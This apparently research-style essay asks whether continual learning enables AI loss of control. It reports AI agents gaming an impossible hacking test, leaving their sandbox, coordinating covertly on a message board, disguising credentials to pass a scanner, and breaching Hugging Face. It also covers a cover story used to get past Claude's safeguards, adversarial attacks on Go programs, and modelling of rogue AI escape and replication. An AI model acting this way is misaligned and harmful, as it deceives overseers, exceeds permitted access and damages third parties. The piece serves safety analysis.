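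The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The completion counts are also somewhat uncertain because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

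### A harder network

AISI then built more difficult ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The attacker's aim is to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

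In completed runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation 12 out of 12 times and its GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. One further run was lost to an infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, presumably for a single fast run.

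These runs were easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The network's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, cautioned that the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

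The models' behavior during the runs is more relevant to continual learning than their perfect score. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security reports that AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. It looks a lot like skill acquisition, since by the end of a run the model could do something to this network that it could not do at the beginning.

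But the model lost what it had learned when the run ended, and the next run had to relearn it, which it did every time without internet access. So the frozen weights already contained the ability to work out an attack on this network, even if they didn't contain the attack itself. A model that can rediscover a method in 15 hours has much less need to remember it, as long as it can run uninterrupted for that long.

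### Whether notes can replace weight updates

In 2026, some people discussing AI safety claimed more generally that good notes and long contexts can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. In the proposed routine, a model does a task with all the relevant material in its context window. It then writes a few short reminders, which every later session loads automatically, and detailed documentation, which later sessions can search when they need it.

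A model's context window seems to have ample room for its notes. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and half is reserved for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of reminders after each, the other half lasts 50 days. At 1,000 tokens of reminders a day, it would last 500 days. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and shorten them.

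Writing good notes is hard because the model has to predict what information a new copy of itself will lack. The proposed remedy is to train this skill by having one copy write notes, giving them to a new copy, and rewarding the model according to how well the new copy does on similar and unrelated tasks. The proposal was a sketch and included no experiment.

The usual objection is that notes store facts but not judgement. In Patel's saxophone example, the students had excellent written instructions and still couldn't play. In an intrusion, judgement includes knowing which lead to pursue, how much evidence is enough and when to give up. Writing down that a particular server was a dead end is much easier than writing down how to recognise the next one.

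GTG-1002 supports the claim for facts, because files of passwords and network maps let the work continue from day to day without any weight updates. It gives more support to the objection when it comes to judgement, since people made the important decisions and had to check the model's findings. Notes could even make the model's overstatements worse, because a later session might treat an invented password as an established fact.

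A standing reminder to test every password before reporting it might have fixed part of this. But the small model that Mirtaheri and colleagues studied skipped checks despite its notes, which is some reason to doubt that a reminder would have helped. A spy agency may want a person to approve each break-in however good the model's judgement is, so the human approvals don't prove that the model needed them.

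No person supplied judgement on Zero Energy. The GPT-6 models spent many hours choosing which ideas to test and when to drop them, and they succeeded every time. This counts against the objection, at least for a job of this length with a clear goal. A model doesn't have to learn judgement on the job if its developer has already trained it to have enough.

However, the differences between models support the objection. GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network as its successors and never solved it. Researchers could test the objection by giving Sol the notes from a successful GPT-6 Astra run, then testing it on Zero Energy and on a network with different weaknesses. If Sol solved only Zero Energy, the notes would have given it steps to follow without the judgement needed to devise them. Success on both would be hard to reconcile with the objection.

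Under this claim, improvements in general ability come from the next model. That is reasonable for companies and spies, who can keep their files and switch to a better model when one comes out. It works less well for an AI that has escaped from its developer. The AI could hand its notes to a newer open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only 4 to 7 months in cyber ability. But the newer model might not share the escaped AI's goals.

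So the two cases support the claim for tasks that last hours or days and rely mostly on skills the model already has. They don't test the 50-day arithmetic or show whether a model can master an unfamiliar field without weight updates.

### The components in the two cases

| Component | GTG-1002 | AISI's simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| Durable memory | Required for a campaign of that size; operators could have replaced it for a few targets | Replaced by one long session, with summaries |
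| Persistent knowledge | Replaced by files on each network | Replaced by in-context learning |
| Skill acquisition | Not used | Replaced by training before release and, on Zero Energy, by experiments within a run |
| Adaptation to opponents | Not used by the model | Not used, because nobody fought back |

Claude did not need to acquire new skills for GTG-1002's campaign because the group relied overwhelmingly on standard, publicly available security tools that Claude could already operate. The only defense the operators are known to have planned for was Claude's own safeguards, which they dealt with by inventing a cover story.

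That worked until the volume of activity exposed the attackers. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them. Nothing the model could have learned about its targets would have helped by then, because Anthropic had noticed the attack and controlled access to the model. A group running an open-weight model on its own machines would not face this problem, but it would still have to get past the defenders of the 30 networks. Neither the espionage campaign nor the simulated attack shows how a frozen model performs when defenders change their methods in response to it.

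## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents chose this target themselves and kept their records on a message board they had improvised on a server OpenAI ran for another purpose. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people had chosen the targets and a scaffold had kept the records. The message board was a shared memory, a record that many copies of a model can read and write. It may have let the agents learn as a group even though none of them changed in any lasting way.

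OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which appeared the same day, reports the findings of six days of work at the company. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, which evaluates AI models. Greenblatt, who had replied to Patel's essay a year earlier, is from the safety group Redwood Research.

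The three investigators had the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Most transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They warn that Sol may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

### An impossible test

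The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a target program with a specified weakness and must use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on July 7 and intended each to work alone. About 95% of those that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to test the models' full capabilities.

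Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified weakness could not lead to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that ran out of legitimate ideas started looking for ways to cheat.

On the evening of July 8, one of them noticed that other agents were using the same server and that it could leave text there for them to read. It asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. During this period, the agents also left their test environment and reached the internet.

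On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online and posted them to the board. The next morning, the same agent found a first way into the company's servers. A second agent confirmed the discovery, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join the attack. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories.

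The two accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, as Fortune (2026) had reported in July. Wijk and colleagues think most were looking for clues about how the test was scored. They had Sol classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it found that about 60 were mainly after information about the scoring and about 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' attempts. If Wijk and colleagues are right, the attack was part of a research project whose results would have helped every agent with an impossible task.

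### What outlived a single run

An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer or used up its budget, and what it had learned was normally lost. On the morning of July 9, an agent arrived on the board with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. It asked for the founder's notes, and the founder sent a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer noted that it could skip inspecting one piece of code because the founder had already inspected it. The newcomer later coordinated hundreds of agents and sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active.

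The board also helped agents that lost their memory. The agents' isolated workspaces sometimes reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages that it had evidently written but did not remember sending. Others began to back up their notes on the board because of the resets.

The scorer ran after an agent had submitted its answer and finished, so no agent could observe it directly. One agent suggested leaving behind a small program that would send a message to the board when the scorer ran. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried this on July 9, and a few of the programs sent messages, but these revealed almost nothing. The coordinator later revived the project and had other agents recruit volunteers. Early on July 11, one volunteer's program sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, and later agents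 used it to improve their own programs. A lone agent could not have made this series of attempts, since each one came at the end of a run.

The group learned from a fatal mistake in a similar way. One agent volunteered to try to reset its own workspace, even though this could crash the workspace permanently, and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

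Discoveries also passed between models. OpenAI reports that one Sol agent used a credential from the board to read protected data. On July 19, agents running on a third model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator access to it. This was part of a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, but it clearly shows later agents starting from earlier agents' results.

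At least three agents seem to have found ways to falsify the record of an agent's actions before another agent's method spread. Two of the three apparently never posted easy-to-use code, and the third agent's run ended seconds after it succeeded. The agent whose method spread had posted a package that others could run. Wijk and colleagues are not certain that this explains the difference, and some of their timestamps may be wrong. If the explanation is right, a shared record helps mainly when agents write for readers who weren't there. A single agent needs the same skill to write notes for its next session.

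### Whether the group learned

By definition, a continual learner makes persistent updates during use. The agents and the board in this incident together meet that definition, though no single agent does. Pacchiardi and colleagues would call this storage-based learning, with the board as the external store.

There is strong evidence that agents used one another's results. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages and found a likely source in the agents' transcripts for all but one, usually down to the exact action that wrote the message. Neither account states that the agents' weights stayed the same in July, but we can infer it because these were evaluation runs, and developers do not normally train a model while testing it.

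The claim that the group achieved more than its members could have separately is also an inference. Running 1,200 agents for days is a huge search, and some of them would have found something without a message board. Sharing matters most when a job has several steps. Suppose a project needs three discoveries in a row, and each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of making any given one. If they work alone, the chance that at least one agent makes all three is about 0.07%. If they share each discovery before moving on to the next, the chance that the group makes all three is (1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰)³, or about 99.7%.

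Those numbers are only an illustration, and they assume that luck is spread evenly, whereas at Hugging Face one agent found both the credentials and the first way in. A very capable agent with a long enough session might have managed a smaller intrusion alone, as the GPT-6 models did on AISI's Zero Energy network. Wijk and colleagues believe that even very long-lived agents of similar ability would probably not have reached several of the group's milestones, but they ran no experiment to check. In the period they studied, the group never found a general way to fool the scorer, which was its main goal.

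Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they concluded that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI was not running any such check, so an agent could have submitted the calculated flag and received full marks. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the nonexistent check, and newcomers picked up the mistake from the board along with everything else.

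A group of agents can accumulate conclusions in a shared record, but it needs feedback to find out which of them are true. The agents at first blamed the unexplained resets on a shortage of computer memory, then dropped that theory when other agents reported resets without a shortage. Their belief about the scorer was harder to correct because no agent ever saw its own score.

### What the agents had learned before July

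The message board of July 8 followed an earlier one, which began in May when agents in OpenAI's training runs started leaving notes on the server. Other agents found the notes and replied. After the server failed on July 4, OpenAI replaced it, which erased all the old messages. This was close to a removal test for the board's contents, because agents launched on July 7 had no access to the old messages. By the afternoon of July 8, some of them were communicating through the new server.

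Training probably helps explain how they did this so quickly. OpenAI reports that it trained the internal research model while the earlier board existed. In rare cases, agents in training had learned to collaborate through improvised channels, and training had then reinforced this behaviour. The company thinks this probably led the agents in July to think of a message board more readily. It also found that the model's training had rewarded some agents for cheating and for probing systems they were not supposed to touch.

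So the weights probably did change because of experience with a message board, but only during training. Under the definitions used here, this counts as training by the developer and not as continual learning, even though nobody at OpenAI intended to teach the agents a habit of making a shared record. Erasing the record will not remove that habit. The same thing could happen at any company that trains agents on many tasks with shared tools.

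### A goal, a capability and an environment

Loss of control plausibly requires three conditions: a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it, and an environment that permits the action. Continual learning is not one of them, though it could help bring about any of them.

The goal in this case was to pass the test by cheating, and it came from the combination of impossible tasks and earlier training. The board helped to spread the project. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned that "peers doing it" was a reason to continue. (Experiments on memory, covered later, look more directly at whether a shared record can spread values.)

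Learning contributed more to capability. The models could already find and exploit security holes when their runs began, and in-context learning let each agent build on its own experiments. The board gave the agents access to tools and credentials they had not found themselves.

The environment had the least to do with learning. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff traced suspicious activity to agents that were using the server as a message board, and advised that the test could continue. OpenAI has since found that running models with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions can make them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. It also thinks its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If these estimates are roughly right, the same models with the same ability to learn would have done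 far less damage in a stricter setting.

The three conditions describe how a loss of control can start more than how long it can last once people try to end it. The incident provides little evidence about how long it can last, because the board was active for less than two weeks and the attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days. Cotra called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. That seems fair, but the incident was far from a catastrophe. The agents took private data and left Hugging Face with a lot of repair work, and then lost their access.

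### How the agents dealt with resistance

The agents were fairly good at getting around automated defences. When Hugging Face's systems rejected them as bots, they tried other routes. When a scanner blocked a file because it contained a password, one agent disguised the password. In both cases, the agents changed their methods to get past an obstacle that stayed the same.

The agents did much less when people intervened. After Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, one agent guessed that a service was down for maintenance and decided to wait, while another told the board that a credential no longer worked. Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans.

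However, the lockout was not a fair test of what the group could do, because the group had already lost its leaders. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine. All eleven of the most important coordinators the investigators identified were gone by then. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until July 20, so for most of the episode no human opponent knew what the agents were.

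The table gives the result for each component.

| Component | Role in the intrusion | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Durable memory | Required for an attack of this size, and supplied by the board; one long session might have been enough for a smaller one | The accounts document the hand-overs and reuse; the comparison with a lone agent is an inference |
| Persistent knowledge | Replaced by reading the board and keeping the results in context | Well documented |
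| Skill acquisition | Replaced by earlier training, in-context learning and tools that agents shared | The shared tools are well documented; the influence of earlier training is OpenAI's judgement |
| Adaptation to opponents | Barely used, apart from ways around automated blocks | Weak, because the main coordinators stopped before people intervened |

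## Go and poker programs against opponents who learn

The defenders acted late in the espionage campaign and at Hugging Face, and nobody fought back on AISI's simulated networks, so these cases show little about how AI adapts to opponents. Games are better for studying this because the opponent plays from the first move and researchers can repeat the contest thousands of times. The most thorough evidence comes from Go and poker programs built between 2017 and 2024. These programs are far narrower than today's language models, which researchers have only recently begun to test in similar ways.

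### A superhuman program with a blind spot

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, a program released in 2019, learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves, and the program searches through possible continuations before choosing one. The amount of searching is measured in visits per move, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much better than the best professionals.

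Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. They could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They assumed those weights would stay fixed, as they do in most released models, so the second program could train over many games against an unchanging opponent.

The first attack exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on points, and it won 99.9% of games. Training the attack took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attack lost all 1,000 games in the next test. When they repeated the training against the patched program, they got an entirely different attack.

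In the second attack, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring of its own. The attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo is more than 99% confident that it will win, and often this changes only one move before the capture. The attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched version, it still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting at which a single move can take over an hour on a good home computer.

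The attacker is a terrible Go player otherwise and loses to amateurs. It had learned one opponent's weakness and little else.

A person could learn to exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

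KataGo kept losing in the same way because it carried nothing over from one game to the next. Its weights were the same in the fifteenth game as in the first, and it had no record of the earlier games to consult. More search helped within a game, but the attacker had also trained against KataGo with more search. In a sample of the attacker's wins against KataGo with little search, KataGo's last chance to save the game came on average about 6 moves before the capture. In wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, it came about 8 moves before, so the trap was harder to foresee.

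Other frozen systems might not be this helpless. Novice Go players can learn the defence from a short explanation. KataGo has no way to take in an explanation, but a language model with a notes file could at least read one.

### What retraining achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began including the ring attack in its training. Only 0.08% of its practice games began from such positions, but this was enough to defeat the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics chip running for one day). The retrained attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

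KataGo lost while it was frozen and its attackers were learning. When KataGo's developers retrained it and the attacker stayed frozen, the attacker lost.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed the contest for another year and tested three defences. One was to keep adding hand-picked positions to KataGo's training, as its developers were already doing. A new ring attack won 65% of games against the network from December 2023 at 4,096 visits. An unrelated attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, won 91% at 512 visits. The developers added positions from both attacks in February 2024, but by May another ring attack was winning 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

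Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. With enough search, the final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence did help. The last attacker from the nine rounds won 42% even at 65,536 visits.

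Finally, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network to test whether KataGo's design caused the weakness. It lost 78% of games to a ring attack. The remaining suspected cause is self-play, because a program that practises only against itself never meets an opponent without the same blind spot.

Tseng and colleagues concluded that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, but none of their defences held against an attacker that could train again. Finding new attacks took much more computing power. In the arms race, training the attackers used 18 times as much as training the defenders. An AI with one rented server and people pursuing it might not be able to do that kind of learning even if it knew how. Tseng and colleagues left for later work the idea of a defender that updates itself while attackers are still looking for a weakness, which would be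 continual learning on the defender's side.

### A poker program that changed overnight

In January 2017, four of the world's best specialists in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em played against Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. Poker players hide their cards and can bet almost any amount, so this version of the game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to work through in advance. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe a program with three parts:

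- A blueprint, which is a strategy for a simplified version of the game. It groups similar situations and treats a bet of $101 as a bet of $100, for example.
- A solver, which works out a more detailed strategy during play once a hand has reached its later stages. It is designed so that the opponent gains nothing, or very little, from the switch.
- A self-improver, which fills gaps in the blueprint between playing days.

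The gaps mattered because rounding costs money when a bet falls far from any size in the blueprint. A player who noticed this could choose awkward bet sizes on purpose. Each day, Libratus recorded the sizes its opponents used most in the first round of betting, so the professionals' search for weaknesses in effect showed where the gaps were. Overnight, it computed good replies to some of the sizes that were both common and far from any in the blueprint, and it added the finished replies by morning.

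Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds (compulsory opening bets) per hand, or about 17,600 big blinds over 120,000 hands in 20 days. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives the lead as $1,766,250 in chips.

Libratus mostly did not adjust its play to exploit its opponents' mistakes. If a program bluffs more often because its opponent folds too much, the opponent can notice and start calling the bluffs. The overnight repairs did not carry this risk because they worked against every opponent.

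Only Libratus learned, but that may not explain why it won and KataGo lost, because the two programs also differed in design. Libratus was built to approximate a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and it could measure the gaps in that strategy by comparing its opponents' bets with the ones its strategy already covered. KataGo didn't detect the threat to its ring of stones until the ring was nearly captured. The professionals played only one match, with the self-improver running, so nobody knows whether Libratus would have won without it. I would not be surprised if it had, since the blueprint and the solver alone had already beaten the previous best poker program.

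Later work has returned to exploiting opponents' mistakes. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that reads earlier hands to find an opponent's weaknesses. The agent won substantially more against deliberately flawed players and remained competitive against players with a near-perfect strategy. The tests used Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, which are far smaller than the game Libratus played.

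### Language models as players

A language model can read an account of earlier rounds and play differently with the same weights. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide each round whether to cooperate or betray each other. When the opponent switched to another strategy halfway through, the models noticed within a few rounds and changed their own. (The paper's comparison with human players is hard to interpret, because it describes the models as slower but also as changing 24.5 rounds earlier.)

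An opponent who switches once is much easier to handle than one who tries to predict you. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested models at hide-and-seek against programs that tried to predict their moves. In each round, both players chose one of two actions. The seeker gained a point if the choices matched and lost one if they did not, and the hider's score was the reverse. Each test had 20 matches of 50 rounds.

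The largest Qwen2.5 model lost an average of 13.0 points per match as seeker against the hardest of the main opponents, which modelled how its opponent learns. So it won only about 37% of rounds, when a coin toss would have won half. A version with less than a twentieth as many weights lost fewer points.

Xie and colleagues could inspect the opposing programs, so they could tell what the models were getting wrong. They gave GPT-5.4 records of six matches and asked it to choose an action at 54 points. It chose the best action 66.7% of the time when it had to estimate what the opponent expected, and 96.3% of the time when they told it. GPT-5.4 was much better at using an accurate picture of its opponent than at forming one. In a small pilot, letting it keep its own notes did not consistently help. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

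Training before release can provide some of the missing ability. After Xie and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on examples of good play, its average score as seeker against the same hard opponent rose from −13.5 to +2.3. But it lost by 14.7 points per match against GPT-5.4 as hider, so what it had learned did not carry over well to a new kind of opponent.

Frozen models can also try to imitate their opponents. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a model reads records of earlier negotiations and plays the other side, with no change to its weights. The imitation is based on the opponent's average behaviour so far, as if the opponent never changed. That could work well against a stubborn seller, but it would work much less well against a security team that revises its methods every week.

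The evidence on whether notes help is mixed. In *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026), seven models played 1,000 hands of poker and wrote their own notes after each hand. A separate test, with 10 pairs of sessions for each model, compared starting with the previous session's notes to starting with none. With the notes, GPT-5.4 averaged about 115 more chips per session, while Kimi K2 averaged about 109 fewer and Claude Opus 4.6 about 43 fewer. Every player started with 1,000 chips, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Singla and colleagues suggest Kimi K2 relied too heavily on outdated notes.

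*From Player to Master* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to try to improve the notes that models write about their opponents. In one example, a model writes after only two hands that its opponent raises too much and that the best response is never to fold to those raises. This might be good advice, but two hands are very little evidence, and a clever opponent could raise too much for two hands on purpose.

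In a larger experiment, *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten models play 900,000 hands of poker in blocks of 100. The models could read the full history of their block and, to help them learn about each other, were shown both players' cards after every hand. But the main score, average winnings over all hands, can't distinguish a model that adapts from one that simply plays well. Comparing the first ten hands of each block with the last ten would be more informative.

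*CodeClash* (2025) is closer to hacking than poker is. Models write programs that compete in a tournament. After each round, the models read the logs and revise their code, which also serves as their memory. They were well behind expert human programmers, even in a version where the human-written programs never changed. But AI coding has improved a great deal since these 2025 models.

### When a contest outlasts the attacker's methods

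In a toy example with invented numbers, an attacker knows 12 ways into an organisation's systems, and the defenders close 3 of them at the end of each week. A frozen attacker, which finds no new ways in, has none left after four weeks, while one that finds 3 new ways each week still has 12 a year later.

More generally, an attacker that starts with *M* methods, finds *f* new ones a week and loses *c* a week has *M* + (*f* − *c*)*t* left after *t* weeks. If *f* is smaller than *c*, the attacker runs out after *M*/(*c* − *f*) weeks. Finding one new method a week would extend the attacker's 4 weeks to 6, and finding two would extend it to 12.

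Whether the attacker needs to adapt depends on its goal. A frozen attacker that has to keep its access for six months fails, even if its first month goes well. One that only has to succeed once, for example by stealing a file or copying itself to a safe place, may finish before it runs out of methods.

Suppose each attacker tries every open method once a week. The frozen attacker gets 12 + 9 + 6 + 3 = 30 tries. If each try has an independent 5% chance of achieving the goal, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The learning attacker gets 48 tries in the same four weeks, which raises the chance to about 91%, so adaptation helps here but isn't necessary.

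If each try has only a 0.5% chance of success, the frozen attacker's overall chance falls to about 14%. The learning attacker can keep going for a year and make 624 tries, which gives it about a 96% chance. So even a scenario that needs only one decisive success can depend on adaptation, if the chance per try is low enough that success usually takes a long contest.

A frozen attacker can make up for its inability to adapt in other ways. If it started with 156 methods, it would last a year. If it could make all its attempts in an afternoon, it would finish before the first fix, so adaptation matters less in fast takeover scenarios than in slow ones. It might also switch to a newer model, if it could get one that shared its goals.

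The biggest weakness of the example is the assumption that a frozen model has a fixed list of methods. The GPT-6 models that solved AISI's Zero Energy network worked out their attacks during the run, so a model with frozen weights can still find new methods, and might keep finding them for a long time. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and KataGo had blind spots even though it worked out its moves afresh in every game. The important question is whether the model can still find methods after the defenders have blocked the kinds it finds most easily.

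How many attack methods a fix stops is also uncertain. One rule about passing completely ended the first attack on KataGo, but retraining from December 2022 to May 2024 stopped only the known versions of the ring attacks and left others open.

### What games leave out

KataGo's opponents had to beat it by playing Go. People facing a hostile AI can also shut down its servers, cancel its accounts or arrest its accomplices, and the AI can bribe or deceive people in ways that Go does not allow. The next case, escaped agents facing attempts to shut them down, involves more of these actions.

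Losing a game also has few lasting consequences. KataGo could lose 14 games and start the fifteenth on equal terms. A hostile AI might lose everything the first time someone detected it, or win so much from one success that nobody could oppose it afterwards. Either way, both sides would have less time to adapt than in a match of 120,000 hands.

Both players in a game also learn who won, whereas an intruder often can't tell why a method stopped working. An agent at Hugging Face, for example, mistook a lockout for maintenance. Players also know they have an opponent, but a company that hasn't noticed an intruder won't change its methods to stop it, so the intruder can succeed without adapting while it stays hidden.

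Finally, the researchers who beat KataGo could practise against an exact copy of it. The developer of an escaped AI would have the same advantage, because the developer would still have the weights and could test how a copy responds to different traps. These tests would predict the escaped AI's behaviour less well as it changed. Continual learning could therefore protect an AI by making it less predictable, even if its new methods were no better than its old ones.

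For a player that has to keep winning against opponents who learn, the removal test gives these results:

| Component | KataGo | Libratus | Language models in repeated games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable memory | Not used | Required for the overnight repairs | Replaced by the session's history; notes carried between sessions had mixed effects |
| Persistent knowledge | Replaced by training before release | Replaced by the blueprint | Replaced by the history in context |
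| Skill acquisition | Replaced by developer retraining, but only against known attacks | Replaced by computation before the match | Partly replaced by training before release |
| Adaptation to opponents | Required, and missing between retrainings | Helpful; nobody tested whether the program could win without it | Present within a session, but unreliable against opponents who also adapt |

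## AI agents operating for months without their developer

An AI that has left its developer has to pay for the computers it runs on. In November 2024, METR described a scenario called rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and evade shutdown. METR regards this as one of two main precursors of AI takeover, along with AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold.

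In this scenario, the AI gets a copy of itself out of its developer's control, earns money, rents computers, runs more copies on them, and survives attempts to shut those copies down.

### What each step needs

An AI's first copy has to leave the developer's control only once. The AI could do this with skills it had at release, in a session long enough to finish. Someone else could also release the weights. Spies steal them in *AI 2027*, and developers of open-weight models publish their models' weights.

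Earning money takes much longer. The AI has to keep track of who has paid, what it has promised and what it owes, which requires durable memory. Persistent knowledge of the business would help, though good records might be enough. The AI could skip this step if it stole money or had a rich human supporter.

Renting computers requires hardly any learning beyond a record of what the AI has rented and when the next payment is due. A human supporter could handle this too.

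Whether the number of copies grows depends mostly on profit. Suppose defenders find and shut down a tenth of the copies every month, and every four surviving copies earn enough each month to start one more. The population then grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125 a month, and 100 copies become about 411 in a year. If defenders shut down a quarter of the copies each month, the factor is 0.75 × 1.25 = 0.9375, and only about 46 are left after a year. At this rate of earning, the population grows only if defenders shut down less than 20% of the copies each month.

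The copies in this example don't have to learn anything, and they don't need a shared memory if each one runs its own business. But a copy's records disappear with its computer unless it has stored them somewhere else, so one long session is a poor substitute for durable memory here.

The example also assumes that defenders remove the same share of copies every month. Real defenders would look for something the copies have in common and might remove nearly all of them at once after finding it. Adapting to opponents therefore matters most in the last step, after a search has begun, as it did for the attacker who ran out of methods as defenders made weekly fixes.

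### How close models have come

In November 2025 METR judged whether OpenAI's agents might become capable of rogue replication within six months. It first tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, on software tasks, and found that the model had an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert about 2 hours and 42 minutes. It then projected past progress forward under aggressive assumptions, which gave 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. (OpenAI had to approve the published account, and METR relied on several of the company's assurances without checking them.)

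METR considered even the projected level too low for rogue replication. A rogue agent would have to carry out complex operations reliably while police and fraud-prevention teams looked for it. Agents also tend to do worse in real settings than on tests. METR noted that agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. It concluded that rogue replication within the six months was "very unlikely" unless progress departed sharply from its trend.

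That forecast covered the period up to May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, is more worrying. METR found it plausible that the agents AI companies use internally could start a small "rogue deployment", in which some of them keep running on their own without anyone's knowledge, and that they had a motive to do so. This is much easier than surviving outside the company, because the company already supplies the weights and computers.

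METR's argument about escaped agents depends on how reliably agents can work when people oppose them. It does not depend on continual learning, because although learning on the job might make an agent more reliable, a better model might too.

*RepliBench*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, tests the skills more directly. It divides autonomous replication into four capabilities: obtaining the weights, getting copies to run on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to the computers while staying outside human control. The institute tested seven models on 20 families of tasks. The best model scored above 50% on 15 families, and on 9 when tested on only the hardest versions of the tasks.

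A model got credit in these scores if any of its ten attempts succeeded. If the attempts are independent, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten means about a 6.7% chance on each attempt. That rate would be enough only for an AI that can fail without being noticed and try again.

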